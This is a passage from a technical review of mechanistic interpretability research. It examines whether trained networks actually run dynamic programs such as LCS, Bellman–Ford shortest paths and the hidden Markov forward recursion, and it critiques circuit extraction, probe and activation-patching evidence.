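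The final test should use strings not used to fit the map, including some with new letter combinations, the LCS equivalent of unseen names. It helps to compare every later cell, as well as the final answer, with the algorithm's prediction, since a map that only influences the output would probably get the intermediate cells wrong. If the map uses only part of the state, removing that part should make the network's answers less accurate.

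*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) restricts the replacements instead of the map. It searches a limited set of simpler mechanisms that could replace parts of the network. This produces an explicit smaller model, which one can then test with interchange interventions. For the LCS, one might replace a cell's learned update with the exact recurrence and check whether the rest of the network still works.

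### Comparing two networks directly

Some of these difficulties come from having to state an algorithm and map it onto the network. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, instead test whether two networks use the same algorithm without specifying what it is. They create variants of each network by altering parts that don't matter for the task. They then check whether the network's internal values are more similar to those of its own variants than to those of the other network. Similarity here means how well a linear transformation converts one set of values into the other.

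The congruity score runs from 0 to 1. It is 0 if each network always resembles its own variant more closely. It is 1 if this happens only half the time, because the comparisons then don't distinguish the networks.

Sun and Toneva tested the method on networks with known algorithms. They wrote six RASP programs that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count duplicates. They hard-coded each program as a transformer and generated 100 variants of it with different architectures and weights. Networks with the same program had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between the sorting and counting groups.

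Sun and Toneva also tested language models on the sentence-completion task with two names. Earlier researchers had found that GPT-2 and Pythia models use different circuits for this task. Congruity averaged 0.13 between the two families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them, although some pairs from different families scored higher than expected. They made the variants using the circuits that the earlier researchers had identified, so the method still requires knowing which parts of a network matter.

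For the LCS, one could compare a trained Match-SRNN with variants of the repaired network and with variants of a network that counts matching cells. High congruity with the repaired network's variants and low congruity with the counting network's variants would support the claim that the trained network runs the LCS program. The test strings would need to give different LCS and match-count tables, as ABCDE and EDCBA do.

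## Extracting a learned Bellman–Ford circuit

Besides swapping a network's internal values one piece at a time, one can test it by removing most of it and checking whether the rest still works. In *MINAR*, He, Jenne and colleagues (2026) did this with a network that computes shortest paths, cutting it from 18,240 connections to 10, few enough to compare each one with the algorithm.

The network reads graphs instead of strings, but finding the LCS is also a shortest-path problem. On the LCS grid, each step right or down has length 1, a diagonal step on a match has length 0, and no other diagonal steps are allowed. The length of a route from corner to corner is m + n minus twice the number of matches it uses. For ABCDE and FACGD, the shortest route has length 10 − 2 × 3 = 4 and passes through the matches A, C and D. Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues (2026), in *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural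 Networks Learn?*, note that many other dynamic programs, including the one for edit distance, are shortest-path problems in the same way. The semiring is min-plus, in which ⊕ is the minimum and ⊗ is addition.

### The algorithm and the network layer

The Bellman–Ford algorithm finds the distance from a source node to every other node of a graph. It starts with 0 at the source and a very large number everywhere else, and then repeats

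$$d_v^{(k+1)} = \min_{u \in N(v)} \big( d_u^{(k)} + w_{uv} \big)$$

where w_uv is the length of the edge from u to v, and N(v) contains the neighbours of v and v itself (at length 0). After k rounds, each node holds the length of its shortest route of at most k edges. Suppose the edges are s–a with length 4, s–b with length 1 and b–a with length 2. After one round from s, a holds 4 and b holds 1. In the second round, a gets min(4, 1 + 2) = 3.

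A graph neural network keeps a list of numbers for each node and updates it using the lists of the node's neighbours. Each layer of He and colleagues' network computes

$$h_v^{(k+1)} = f_{\mathrm{up}}\Big(h_v^{(k)},\; \min_{u \in N(v)} f_{\mathrm{agg}}\big(h_u^{(k)}, w_{uv}\big)\Big)$$

Here f_agg and f_up are small feedforward networks with learned weights. If f_agg adds its two inputs and f_up returns the minimum unchanged, the layer performs one round of Bellman–Ford. The architecture computes the minimum exactly, as tropical attention does with the maximum, so this network doesn't need sharp gates.

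*What Can Neural Networks Reason About?* (Xu, Li et al., 2019) named this kind of match algorithmic alignment. A network aligns with an algorithm if replacing its learned modules with suitable functions, each easy to learn, makes it run the algorithm. A graph network only has to learn one round of Bellman–Ford, while an ordinary feedforward network has to learn the whole loop. Xu and colleagues proved that better alignment reduces the number of training examples needed, but only when the modules are trained in turn, each on its own correct outputs.

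Xu and colleagues measured only the accuracy of the answers, and their networks added up the neighbours' messages instead of taking a minimum. On one shortest-path task, Bellman–Ford needs seven rounds, but networks with four rounds got 94% of answers right, compared with 95% for networks with seven. They attribute the four-round networks' accuracy to alignment with an optimised version of the algorithm. Accurate answers therefore didn't show which version of the algorithm a network was running, if any.

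*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) explains why the built-in minimum matters. A feedforward network with rectifiers quickly becomes linear outside the range of its training data. Adding a distance and an edge length is linear, so a network with a built-in minimum only has to learn a linear function, which it can extrapolate. A network that sums its messages has to learn a nonlinear function, and such networks did not extrapolate well on shortest paths in the paper's experiments.

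Dudzik and Veličković (2022), in *Graph Neural Networks are Dynamic Programmers*, pointed out that the claimed link between graph neural networks and dynamic programming still rested on one example, Bellman–Ford. They described both in the same three steps: copy values from nodes to edges, combine them into messages with ⊗, and collect the messages at each node with ⊕. Neural networks use ordinary multiplication for ⊗ and addition for ⊕, while Bellman–Ford uses addition and the minimum. This alignment concerns only what a network can do, so it doesn't show that a trained network has learned Bellman–Ford.

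### When a low training loss forces the algorithm

Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths* that, under certain conditions, a network with a low enough training loss must be running Bellman–Ford. The network must take minima over neighbours and have at least K layers to learn K rounds. The training set must include a specific collection of small graphs, most of them paths with K + 1 edges. The loss is the mean absolute error plus η times the number of nonzero parameters.

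The proof works by counting nonzero parameters. Suppose a network has two layers, one for each of two rounds of Bellman–Ford, and each f_agg and f_up has two layers of weights. Each f_up needs at least one nonzero weight in each of its layers to pass a signal through, so the two f_up need four in total. Each f_agg needs the same, plus one more because it has to read both a distance and an edge length, so the two f_agg need six. These ten are enough to run the algorithm exactly, so the lowest possible loss is 10η. If a network's loss is within ε of this minimum, and ε is smaller than η, it can't have an eleventh nonzero parameter. It can't have only nine either, because its errors on the training graphs would raise the loss by more than removing a parameter lowers it.

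With so few parameters, the network reduces to

$$h_v^{(k)} = \mu_k \min_{u \in N(v)} \big( h_u^{(k-1)} + \nu_k\, w_{uv} \big)$$

and the training paths determine the constants μ and ν, except for one scale factor. The network can store the distances after the first round at half their size, for example, if the second round doubles them again. On any graph, however large, its answers are then within a factor of 1 ± Mε of the correct ones, where M is the number of nodes in the training graphs that the source can reach. The theorem therefore gives state match as well as output match, since the values after the first round are also Bellman–Ford's, up to scale.

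The result does not guarantee that training reaches such a low loss. Gradient descent can't directly minimise the number of nonzero parameters, because that number changes in jumps rather than smoothly. Nerem and colleagues therefore penalised the sum of the parameters' absolute values (an L₁ penalty) in their experiments. This gave a test error of 0.006, compared with 0.288 without the penalty. When they ran the trained two-round network three times to get six rounds, the error on graphs with 1,000 nodes was 0.0041 with the penalty and 0.0951 without it.

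Wittig and colleagues prove a similar theorem for a weighted L₁ penalty with only K + 1 training paths, but the strength of the penalty and the edge lengths in those paths grow exponentially with K. For two strings of 100 letters, K could be as large as 200. They also prove a more general theorem for other dynamic programs, but it requires a fixed limit on the number of rounds and a training set that covers the whole space of inputs. Neither theorem guarantees that gradient descent will find the solution.

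### How MINAR finds a circuit

He and colleagues trained a two-layer network of this kind on graphs with at most six nodes, using an L₁ penalty, and tested it on 300 graphs with up to 200 nodes. MINAR represents the network as a diagram with one point for each neuron and one connection for each weight. The network uses the same weights at every node of the input graph, so the diagram shows each connection only once.

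The method starts with pairs of inputs, each containing a graph and a corrupted copy with the same nodes and edges. In the copy, every edge has length 0 and the starting values are reversed, so the source gets 1,000 and all other nodes get 0. This removes the information that Bellman–Ford needs but keeps the two graphs aligned, which allows a node-by-node comparison.

One could measure a connection's importance by removing it and running the network again, but this would take a separate run for each of the 18,240 connections. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward runs and one backward run. Let z_i be the output of neuron i on the clean graph and z′_i its output on the corrupted one. The score of the connection from i to j is

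$$(z'_i - z_i)\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \psi_j}$$

where 𝓛 is the difference between the network's clean and corrupted outputs and ψ_j is the value of neuron j. The first factor is the change in the signal, and the second is the sensitivity of 𝓛 to the neuron that receives it. If the signal falls from 3 to 1 and the derivative is 0.5, the score is −1. This is a straight-line approximation, which can be poor if a rectifier switches on or off between the two inputs. A more careful variant averages the derivative over 20 inputs between the corrupted graph and the clean one.

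MINAR averages the scores over all nodes and graphs before taking the absolute value, so an important connection can get a low score if its effects have opposite signs on different graphs.

To build the circuit, MINAR takes the highest-scoring connection not yet included, finds the input-to-output path through it with the highest total score, and adds the whole path. It repeats this a set number of times. A circuit made of complete paths can run as a network by itself, whereas keeping only the highest-scoring connections could leave some that receive no input or never reach the output.

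### Ten connections out of 18,240

The circuit that MINAR found has ten connections, the number that Nerem and colleagues' proof predicts.

| Network | Test loss |
|---|---|
| Full network | 0.0578 |
| Circuit alone | 0.0545 |
| Full network without the circuit | 21,870 |

A circuit is sufficient if it performs the task alone, and necessary if the network fails without it. The evidence for sufficiency is strong. The loss of 0.0545 is the sum of the relative errors at all nodes within two steps of the source, averaged over the graphs, so the typical error at a single node is even smaller.

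The figure of 21,870 is less informative than it looks. The loss divides the true distance by the network's output, so outputs near zero make the loss very large. A node at distance 5 with an output of 0.001 adds 4,999. The circuit is also a chain in which every link matters, so removing even one link should ruin the answers. The test confirms that the network depends on some part of the circuit, but not that it depends on all ten connections.

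*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) distinguishes four grades of minimality. In the weakest, the circuit contains at least one component it needs. In the second, removing any single component breaks the circuit, and in the third, so does removing any group of components. In the strongest, no smaller circuit in the network works. The paper gives an example that meets the second standard but not the third, in which three components holding y, x and x are combined by "exclusive or". Removing any one of them changes the result, but removing both copies of x does not, because they cancel. The Bellman–Ford circuit meets the strongest standard, since no network with fewer than ten nonzero parameters can be accurate on the training graphs.

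Hadad and colleagues also discuss weaknesses in the usual tests of circuits. Setting everything outside a circuit to zero can produce internal values that never occurred in training, and a circuit that matches the network on a sample of inputs may stop matching it when those inputs change slightly. These problems are less serious here because the penalty had already pushed most of the other weights towards zero, and ten weights are few enough to check directly by multiplying them along each path.

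He and colleagues removed connections but did not run interchange interventions, so they didn't measure causal match. However, if the ten weights have the form in the theorem, we can work out the result of any swap by hand. In the example with s, a and b, suppose that after the first round we replace b's distance of 1 with 3, at the network's own scale. The second round then computes a's distance as min(4, 3 + 2) = 4 instead of 3, as the algorithm would.

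Attribution patching wasn't necessary to find the circuit, because ranking the connections by the size of their weights identified the same ten. Another simple method, ranking them by the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight, needed twelve. The penalised training had already mostly isolated the circuit. Networks trained from four other random starting points contained circuits that worked the same way but used different neurons.

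### The circuit keeps shrinking after the network generalises

The full network did well on the large test graphs after about 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data), but the ten connections of the final circuit did not work alone until about epoch 3,000. He and colleagues found a working circuit with 73 connections at epoch 1,000 and one with 31 at epoch 2,000. The extra connections were part of the computation that generalised, and the penalty gradually concentrated that computation in fewer neurons. In other networks, by contrast, researchers have seen training remove leftover circuits that had memorised examples or used crude rules.

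A network can therefore generalise long before its circuit is easy to interpret. Stopping training at epoch 1,000 would have produced about equally good answers, but left 73 connections to compare with Bellman–Ford instead of ten.

An earlier version of the experiment left each node out of its own neighbourhood. The built-in minimum then covered only the neighbours, so f_up had to learn to compare their best offer with the node's current value. The resulting circuit had 17 connections and used the identity

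$$\min(a, b) = a - \max(0,\, a - b)$$

For a = 5 and b = 3, this gives 5 − 2 = 3. The learned weights for the comparison were 0.59 and −0.61, close to equal and opposite. Gradient descent can therefore learn to compute the minimum of two numbers, though the final circuit took about 18,000 epochs to work by itself. With the standard starting values, the comparisons that matter in the first round are between very different numbers, such as 0 and more than 1,000. We therefore learn little from the test graphs about how precise the learned minimum is when two values are close.

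### A shortcut that the test graphs missed

He and colleagues also trained a network to do two tasks at once: compute the distances and identify which nodes the source can reach within two steps. Breadth-first search solves the second task by spreading outwards from the source one step at a time, ignoring edge lengths. The network received a separate input for the second task, set to 1 at the source and 0 elsewhere. It classified every node correctly on the large test graphs.

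MINAR found a circuit with 11 of the network's 18,432 connections, nearly identical to the one for Bellman–Ford alone. The network computed its reachability output as

$$-0.2927\,h + 2.6463$$

where h is its internal value for the shortest-path distance. The output is positive, meaning "reachable", when h is below about 9.04. This works because nodes that the source can't reach keep a very large value. The network had not learned a separate breadth-first search.

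The test graphs didn't reveal this because the distances to reachable nodes were short enough to fall on the right side of the threshold. Longer edges should expose it. If h is the distance itself, a node joined to the source by an edge of length 4 gets an output of 1.48, while one joined by an edge of length 20 gets −3.21 and counts as unreachable. Multiplying every edge length by a positive constant doesn't change which nodes are reachable, so it would make a good test, but it is hard to know the test is needed before seeing the circuit.

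On its own, the circuit classified 98.31% of nodes correctly, compared with 100% for the full network, so some of the other connections must help with the remaining nodes. Without the circuit, the network's accuracy fell to 81.98%, which is the score for calling every node reachable.

### Seven algorithms in one network

He and colleagues then applied MINAR to a network that had learned seven graph algorithms together, mostly from the CLRS benchmark. Each node takes maxima over its neighbours' messages, and the part of the network shared by all seven tasks has 99,712 connections. The training graphs had 4 to 16 nodes.

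| Task | Accuracy, 16 nodes | Accuracy, 80 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 99.90% | 98.25% |
| Depth-first search | 70.73% | 36.42% |
| Dijkstra (shortest paths) | 93.37% | 81.50% |
| Prim (minimum spanning tree) | 81.15% | 48.18% |
| Bellman–Ford | 93.75% | 82.55% |
| Articulation points | 94.63% | 97.42% |
| Bridges | 78.68% | 88.22% |

(A minimum spanning tree connects all nodes at the lowest total length. Articulation points and bridges are nodes and edges whose removal disconnects the graph.)

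On larger graphs, the network gets about a sixth of the Bellman–Ford answers wrong, so its outputs don't fully match the algorithm's. The circuits can at most show where the network does its imperfect computation. He and colleagues scored each circuit on how well it preserves the network's predictions when it runs alone and how much the predictions change when it is removed. On most tasks, ranking connections by weight did worse than the gradient-based methods, though the Bellman–Ford results might suggest the opposite. The method that had needed twelve connections on the Bellman–Ford network often did better than attribution patching on these tasks.

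Each of the larger circuits contained 500 high-scoring connections, under 1% of the shared part of the network. The circuits for Dijkstra, Prim and Bellman–Ford overlapped strongly, as did those for depth-first search, articulation points and bridges. This suggests that the network reuses components for related tasks, but not that these components carry out a shared algorithm. Dijkstra and Bellman–Ford have the same inputs and correct outputs in this benchmark, and Prim also uses edge lengths, so the overlap could come partly from shared handling of the inputs. He and colleagues derived a recurrence from the smaller circuits but not from these.

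### How much the architecture and the penalty contributed

The ten-connection circuit is still the clearest case of a trained network running a dynamic program, but the network had little left to learn. The designers supplied the graph, the starting values, the minimum operation and the number of rounds. The network learned only to add two numbers at a consistent scale and pass the result on.

Networks without a built-in minimum operation may solve shortest-path problems differently. In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to predict shortest paths on graphs with up to ten nodes. The transformers' internal values correlated with the spectral decomposition of the line graph, which gives each edge of the original graph coordinates based on how the edges connect. This led them to an approximate algorithm that builds a path by greedily choosing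 each next node using these coordinates. The correlation doesn't prove that the transformers run this algorithm, and it gives no reason to assume that they run Bellman–Ford.

The penalty may be hard to apply to a gated network such as Match-SRNN, which needs large weights to make its softmax sharp. The Bellman–Ford circuit computes its minimum exactly, so it can work with moderate weights. Penalising the number of nonzero weights would work for both networks, but gradient descent can't minimise that number directly.

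The network is also limited to two rounds. Each round has its own weights, so a network with two-layer modules needs at least 5K nonzero parameters for K rounds. The LCS grid for two five-letter strings can require ten rounds, which would take either at least 50 nonzero parameters or five passes through a two-round network. Nerem and colleagues' experiment with three passes suggests that repeating a learned step can work.

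## Whether transformers run the forward recursion on hidden Markov sequences

The Bellman–Ford network applies a learned step a fixed number of times. A program that reads a sequence needs one step per symbol, but a transformer has the same number of layers regardless of sequence length. Hidden Markov models are useful for testing how transformers handle this mismatch. Their dynamic program, the forward recursion, is simple, its intermediate values are known exactly, and it sums probabilities instead of taking a maximum.

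### The forward recursion

A hidden Markov model (HMM) is a random process that produces a string of symbols. At each step it is in one of several hidden states. It emits a symbol and then moves to its next state, both with probabilities that depend only on the current state. In the terms used earlier, it is a weighted automaton whose weights are probabilities. An observer sees the symbols and has to infer the states.

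Suppose there are two states, equally likely at the start. The process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and switches with probability 0.1. State 1 emits A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, and state 2 does the reverse. Let α_t(j) be the total probability of all hidden paths that end in state j at step t and emit the observed symbols. Then

$$\alpha_t(j) = e_j(o_t) \sum_i \alpha_{t-1}(i)\, p_{ij}$$

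where p_ij is the probability of moving from state i to state j, and e_j(o_t) is the probability that state j emits the symbol o_t. This is the forward recursion. For the symbols A, A, B it gives:

| | After A | After AA | After AAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| α for state 1 | 0.4 | 0.296 | 0.0538 |
| α for state 2 | 0.1 | 0.026 | 0.0424 |
| Belief in state 1 | 0.8 | 0.919 | 0.559 |

The entry 0.296, for example, is 0.8 × (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.1). Dividing a column by its sum gives the belief, which is the probability of each state given the symbols so far. The best possible prediction of the next symbol follows from the belief. After AAB, the next symbol is A with probability 0.53.

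The recursion is a dynamic program with one cell for each state and step. Each new symbol doubles the number of hidden paths but adds only two cells to the table, because multiplication distributes over addition. The Viterbi algorithm, which takes a maximum instead of a sum, finds that the most likely path for AAB stays in state 1 throughout and has probability 0.052. The probabilities of all eight paths sum to 0.096.

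The difficulty of selecting a single option with softmax therefore matters less here than for the LCS. Multiplication is harder for attention, because attention adds contributions from different positions, while the recursion multiplies each new symbol's probabilities into a belief that already combines all the earlier symbols.

### Other ways to get the same predictions

A transformer that computed each belief from the belief at the previous position would need a new layer for every symbol. Doubling, as for the LCS, is one of at least two alternatives. It works here because each symbol's update is a matrix multiplication, apart from the division at the end. Hu, Liu and Jin (2024) prove in *On Limitation of Transformer for Learning HMMs* that a transformer with L layers can fit any HMM on sequences of at least 2^L symbols.

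They also trained transformers on five million sequences of 120 symbols from each of several HMMs. For HMMs with random probabilities, a fixed number of layers was enough at every length. For structured HMMs, in which old symbols stay important, the required depth grew roughly with the logarithm of the length, as it would with doubling. On one HMM that rarely reveals its state, transformers performed poorly even on short sequences. Recurrent networks, which can update a belief symbol by symbol, learned all of these processes faster and with lower error.

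The other alternative is to ignore old symbols. In the two-state example, each transition multiplies the difference between any two beliefs by 0.8, the second-largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix. If the last six symbols are all A, using only those six gives a belief of 0.964 in state 1, and the full recursion gives 0.963 even if a long run of B's came before them. But if the last six symbols are BABABA and a long run of A's came first, the recursion gives 0.747 and the six-symbol window gives 0.653. Strings with ambiguous recent symbols can therefore distinguish the two methods where typical strings may not.

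### Beliefs in the activations

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for the beliefs inside trained transformers. The residual stream is the list of numbers at each position that every layer reads and adds to. One of their processes, Mess3, has three hidden states and three symbols. Each belief is a set of three probabilities, or a point in a triangle, and the beliefs for all possible sequences form a fractal. They trained a transformer to predict the next symbol and fitted a linear map from its 64 final activations to the correct belief, and the fractal appeared in the mapped activations.

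The fractal became sharper during training, and a map fitted to 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%. When the beliefs were shuffled among the inputs, the fitted map sent every point to the centre of the triangle, so the fractal was not an artefact of fitting a map to many activations.

In Mess3, the next-symbol probabilities determine the belief, so a network that predicts well has to carry the belief in some form. A second process, which emits two random bits followed by their exclusive or, is more informative because some of its 36 distinct beliefs give the same next-symbol probabilities. The distances between the network's representations closely followed the distances between beliefs (R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and only loosely followed the distances between next-symbol predictions (0.31). The network had therefore kept information that it would need only for later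 symbols. No single layer contained all of this information, and the map worked only on the activations of all layers together.

This shows state match for the beliefs under a linear translation. It is weaker evidence that the network runs the recursion, because any ideal predictor has to distinguish these beliefs, however it computes them. Shai and colleagues note that they did not test whether the network performs Bayesian updating.

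X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, adds a control that shuffling doesn't provide, which is to run the same probe on a transformer with random weights. The study used two-layer transformers and HMMs with four states and six symbols, and made the symbols more or less informative about the state. The table gives the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the probe's beliefs and the correct ones, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are (0 means identical):

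| Symbols | Trained network | Untrained network | Last four symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 0.0291 | 0.0319 | 0.0272 |
| Less informative | 0.0246 | 0.0247 | 0.0114 |
| Barely informative | 0.0029 | 0.0029 | 0.0004 |

The probe did about as well on untrained networks as on trained ones, and better when it received only the last four symbols. Random weights preserve much of the information about recent symbols, which nearly determine the belief. A good probe fit therefore doesn't show that training created the representation.

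The networks in this study, however, were trained for at most 30 passes through 1,200 sequences in batches of 256, or about 150 weight updates. Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, trained 16 transformers on Mess3 for 10 million updates, ten times as many as Shai and colleagues used. The probe's error kept falling, roughly as a power law, along with the prediction error. So training refines the beliefs, even if a crude version is available from the start.

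Farrugia-Roberts continued one run to 100 million updates. After about 30 million, the probe's error stopped falling, then rose and began to level off. If the network were approaching the exact beliefs, the error should have kept falling. Farrugia-Roberts suggests that the network may instead approach a nearby representation that its architecture can express. However, this is a single run, and the proposed model of it doesn't fit the numbers closely.

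X also tested whether the activations affect the output. It sorted activations into four groups, one for each hidden state, and replaced one activation with another from the same group or a different one. With informative symbols, a replacement from a different group changed the output by 0.236 on the KL measure, and one from the same group by only 0.009. With barely informative symbols, both changes were tiny (0.003 and 0.001). The groups also revealed the HMM's transition probabilities when the symbols were informative, but so did groups from an untrained network. Training clearly improved this result only at the middle level of informativeness.

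### An almost exact match in entropy

*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) reports the closest agreement with the recursion's answers. Each sequence comes from a new random HMM with five states and five symbols, and begins with a header that encodes the HMM's probabilities. The network can't memorise any one HMM, so it has to combine the header with the symbols.

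Agarwal and colleagues trained a nine-layer transformer on sequences with 20 observations and compared the entropy of its predictions with the entropy that the forward recursion gives. They then tested it on longer sequences:

| Observations | Average entropy error, in bits |
|---|---|
| 20 (training length) | 0.000075 |
| 30 | 0.0125 |
| 50 | 0.0288 |

The largest possible entropy with five options is 2.32 bits, so even the error at 50 observations is small. It is still nearly 400 times the error at the training length. Renaming the hidden states in the header didn't change the accuracy.

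Agarwal and colleagues take the smooth increase in error past 20 observations as strong evidence of a recursive algorithm that works the same way at every position. But nine layers can't carry out 20 updates in sequence, let alone 50, if each update requires the previous belief. The network must use another method, such as doubling or a long window of recent observations. In HMMs with random probabilities, the influence of earlier observations also tends to fade quickly, which makes a window more accurate.

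Entropy can't distinguish a belief of (0.8, 0.2) from one of (0.2, 0.8), so Agarwal and colleagues also compared the full distributions at the training length. They report an average KL divergence of 0.00011 and an average total variation distance of 0.018. These figures can't both be right, because by Pinsker's inequality a divergence that small allows an average distance of at most about 0.007, or 0.015 if the distance is defined without the usual factor of one half.

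The paper also describes the training target in two ways, as the next symbol in one place and as the distribution over hidden states in another. If the second is correct, the network was trained to output that distribution directly. In either case, the results are evidence only that the network's outputs match those of the forward recursion.

Another of their experiments shows that a model can be accurate at the training length and still be inaccurate on longer sequences. They trained a version without attention in its top two layers. Its error was 0.0016 bits with 20 observations, but 0.56 with 30 and 1.79 with 50.

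Accuracy also varies between similar networks. In the comparison of architectures, another transformer of about the same size had an error of 0.049 bits, roughly 650 times that of the best one. Mamba's error was 0.024 bits, and its final activations formed five clusters, one for each most likely hidden state. An LSTM failed, with an error of 0.41 bits. Recurrent networks did better than transformers in Hu and colleagues' experiments, but those networks could store one HMM in their weights, while this LSTM had to read a new one from the header and use it in every update.

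### Separate corrections instead of a recursion

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out how a one-layer transformer computes beliefs for Mess3. Its attention head can read individual symbols, but it can't read a finished belief from the previous position. They derived what it could compute under this constraint:

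$$r_t = \pi + \sum_{s=1}^{t} \big(\Pr(S_t \mid o_s) - \pi\big)$$

Here π is the belief before any symbols, and Pr(S_t | o_s) is the belief about the current state from the symbol at step s alone. Each symbol adds its own correction, as if there were no others. In the two-state example, an A adds 0.3 to the belief in state 1 and a B subtracts 0.3, and each correction shrinks to 0.8 of its size at every later step:

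| Symbols | Forward recursion | Sum of corrections |
|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.919 | 1.040 |
| AAB | 0.559 | 0.632 |
| ABA | 0.753 | 0.752 |

The first sum isn't a valid probability, so the feedforward part of the layer adjusts it in the trained networks. After attention, the activations formed a fractal that closely matched the sum of corrections. The feedforward part then stretched and compressed it into the fractal of correct beliefs.

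The theory also predicts that attention weights should shrink with distance by the same factor as the corrections, whatever the symbols are, and they did. For some versions of Mess3 this factor is negative, so the corrections alternate in sign. Because attention weights can't be negative, one head shouldn't be enough. Networks with one head did worse on these versions, and a second head, whose contributions point in the opposite direction, solved the problem.

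Piotrowski and colleagues found the closest agreement when the symbols were moderately informative, and the deviations grew outside that range. They didn't test the account by changing internal values, but they did predict the attention weights and the need for a second head, which is much more specific than fitting a probe. A probe on the final activations of these networks recovers the same beliefs that the forward recursion produces, even though the networks never compute one belief from another.

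### An HMM's output without its hidden states

Recurrent networks process one symbol at a time, so depth doesn't prevent them from running the recursion. *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (Torre, Viscione and colleagues, 2025) studies such networks on a different task, in which they receive random noise and have to generate strings with the same statistics as an HMM's. This task has no observations to interpret, so it doesn't require the forward recursion, but one might still expect the network to have a stable internal state for each hidden state.

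Without noise, the network's activity always settled at a single point. With noise, it moved around a loop, moving slowly through regions that favoured particular symbols and quickly between them. For HMMs whose states form a chain, increasing the number of states from two to five added no slow regions. Instead, the network produced the finer differences by changing how its output depended on the position along the loop.

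In the two-state case, Torre and colleagues traced the jumps to two groups of three "kick neurons". Larger groups of neurons activate the kick neurons after accumulating enough noise. Silencing the kick neurons trapped the activity in one region, and doubling their activity made it overshoot. These interventions provide causal evidence for a mechanism that reproduces an HMM's output with continuous movement instead of discrete states.

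### Twelve language models and 75 settings

Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, tested language models trained on ordinary text. They took 12 open models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and gave them strings from HMMs without any further training. The models had to work out the process from the string itself. The 75 settings all had four hidden states and combined five levels of randomness in the transitions, five in the emissions, and alphabets of 2, 4 or 8 symbols. Each setting had 4,096 strings, and Dai and colleagues compared the models' predictions with those of several algorithms at lengths from 4 to 4,096 symbols:

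| Algorithm | How it predicts the next symbol |
|---|---|
| Forward recursion | Updates a belief using the HMM's true probabilities |
| Baum–Welch | Estimates the probabilities in repeated passes, then runs the forward recursion |
| Spectral | Estimates update matrices from the frequencies of single symbols, pairs and triples, then updates a belief with them |
| Linear n-gram | Adds up a learned contribution from each of the last n symbols |
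| Non-linear n-gram | Learns a separate prediction for each combination of the last n symbols |

In most settings, the models' predictions approached those of the forward recursion as the string got longer, most consistently for the Qwen models. The OLMo models got worse on long strings, and Llama 3.1 8B dropped sharply at 4,096 symbols. In the setting with no randomness, where the string is one repeated symbol, most models failed to keep predicting that symbol. Dai and colleagues excluded this setting.

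None of the algorithms matched the models in every setting. Dai and colleagues ruled out Baum–Welch because it predicts well even on very short strings, where the language models don't. But Baum–Welch was given the number of hidden states, unlike the models. The result counts against Baum–Welch's way of estimating the probabilities, though it doesn't rule out a network that estimates them more slowly and then runs the forward recursion.

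#### The probe and the patches

Dai and colleagues then examined Qwen-3-1.7B, which has 28 layers and 2,048 activations at each position. Their probe projects a layer's activations onto the k directions in which they vary most, then fits a linear map from these projections to an algorithm's internal values. On an HMM with three states, the probe with k = 243 recovered the correct beliefs almost perfectly from layer 1 onwards. With k = 9, it worked well in the early and late layers but less well in between.

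To see whether the model uses these values, they took 1,024 pairs of strings for which the algorithm's most probable value differed. They ran the model on one string and changed its activations at the last position using those from the other string. The three patches allow less and less information through:

| Patch | What it replaces |
|---|---|
| Full residual | All activations at one layer and position |
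| Subspace | Only the k directions that the probe reads from |
| Probe-inverse | The smallest change that makes the probe read the other string's value |

They scored each patch by interchange intervention accuracy, which here means the share of pairs for which the model's top prediction became the one the algorithm makes from the inserted value.

The test used two HMMs, each with four states and four symbols. In the first, the state changes slowly and the symbols are noisy, so a good prediction needs a long history. In the second, the latest symbol nearly identifies the state. With k = 8, all three patches of the forward recursion's belief steered the model's predictions for both HMMs, but for the first HMM they failed in layers 0 to 2. Even replacing all activations in those layers had little effect, though the probe could already decode the belief from them.

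This failure makes sense if the later layers collect the history again. A patch at the last position doesn't change the earlier positions, so attention can still read the original symbols from them. The probe may still succeed in these layers because a little information about recent symbols is enough for a good estimate of the belief, as the results from X's untrained networks suggest.

OLMo-2-1B is a less clear example of the same gap. The probe read the beliefs well, but the patches failed throughout, including the full residual patch. After the last layer, replacing all activations makes the model's output identical to its output on the other string. Since the patch failed even there, the model's ordinary predictions must disagree with the algorithm's, which is expected given its poor performance on these tasks. The failure therefore doesn't show whether the model uses the beliefs that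 the probe can read.

#### The case for a finite window

Dai and colleagues repeated the patches with the internal values of the other algorithms, including the bigram, which predicts from the latest symbol alone. The probe could read the bigram's values for both HMMs. Patching them had almost no effect for the HMM that needs a long history, but for the other HMM it worked nearly as well as patching the correct belief. Values from the linear n-gram with n = 4 had a strong effect for both HMMs, and for the long-history HMM the effect was clearly stronger than with the bigram or spectral values. The model's predictions on that HMM also agreed closely with the linear n-gram's after 64 symbols, but still differed from those of the bigram and spectral algorithms after 4,096.

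Dai and colleagues also trained a one-layer, one-head transformer on a single three-state HMM. Its attention concentrated on about the last six symbols, and this window grew when the state changed more slowly or the symbols were noisier. After attention, the activations encoded each recent symbol separately, as in the linear n-gram, but the final predictions matched those of the non-linear n-gram almost perfectly. Attention gathers the recent symbols, and the feedforward part combines them non-linearly. Piotrowski and colleagues found the same split in their one-layer networks.

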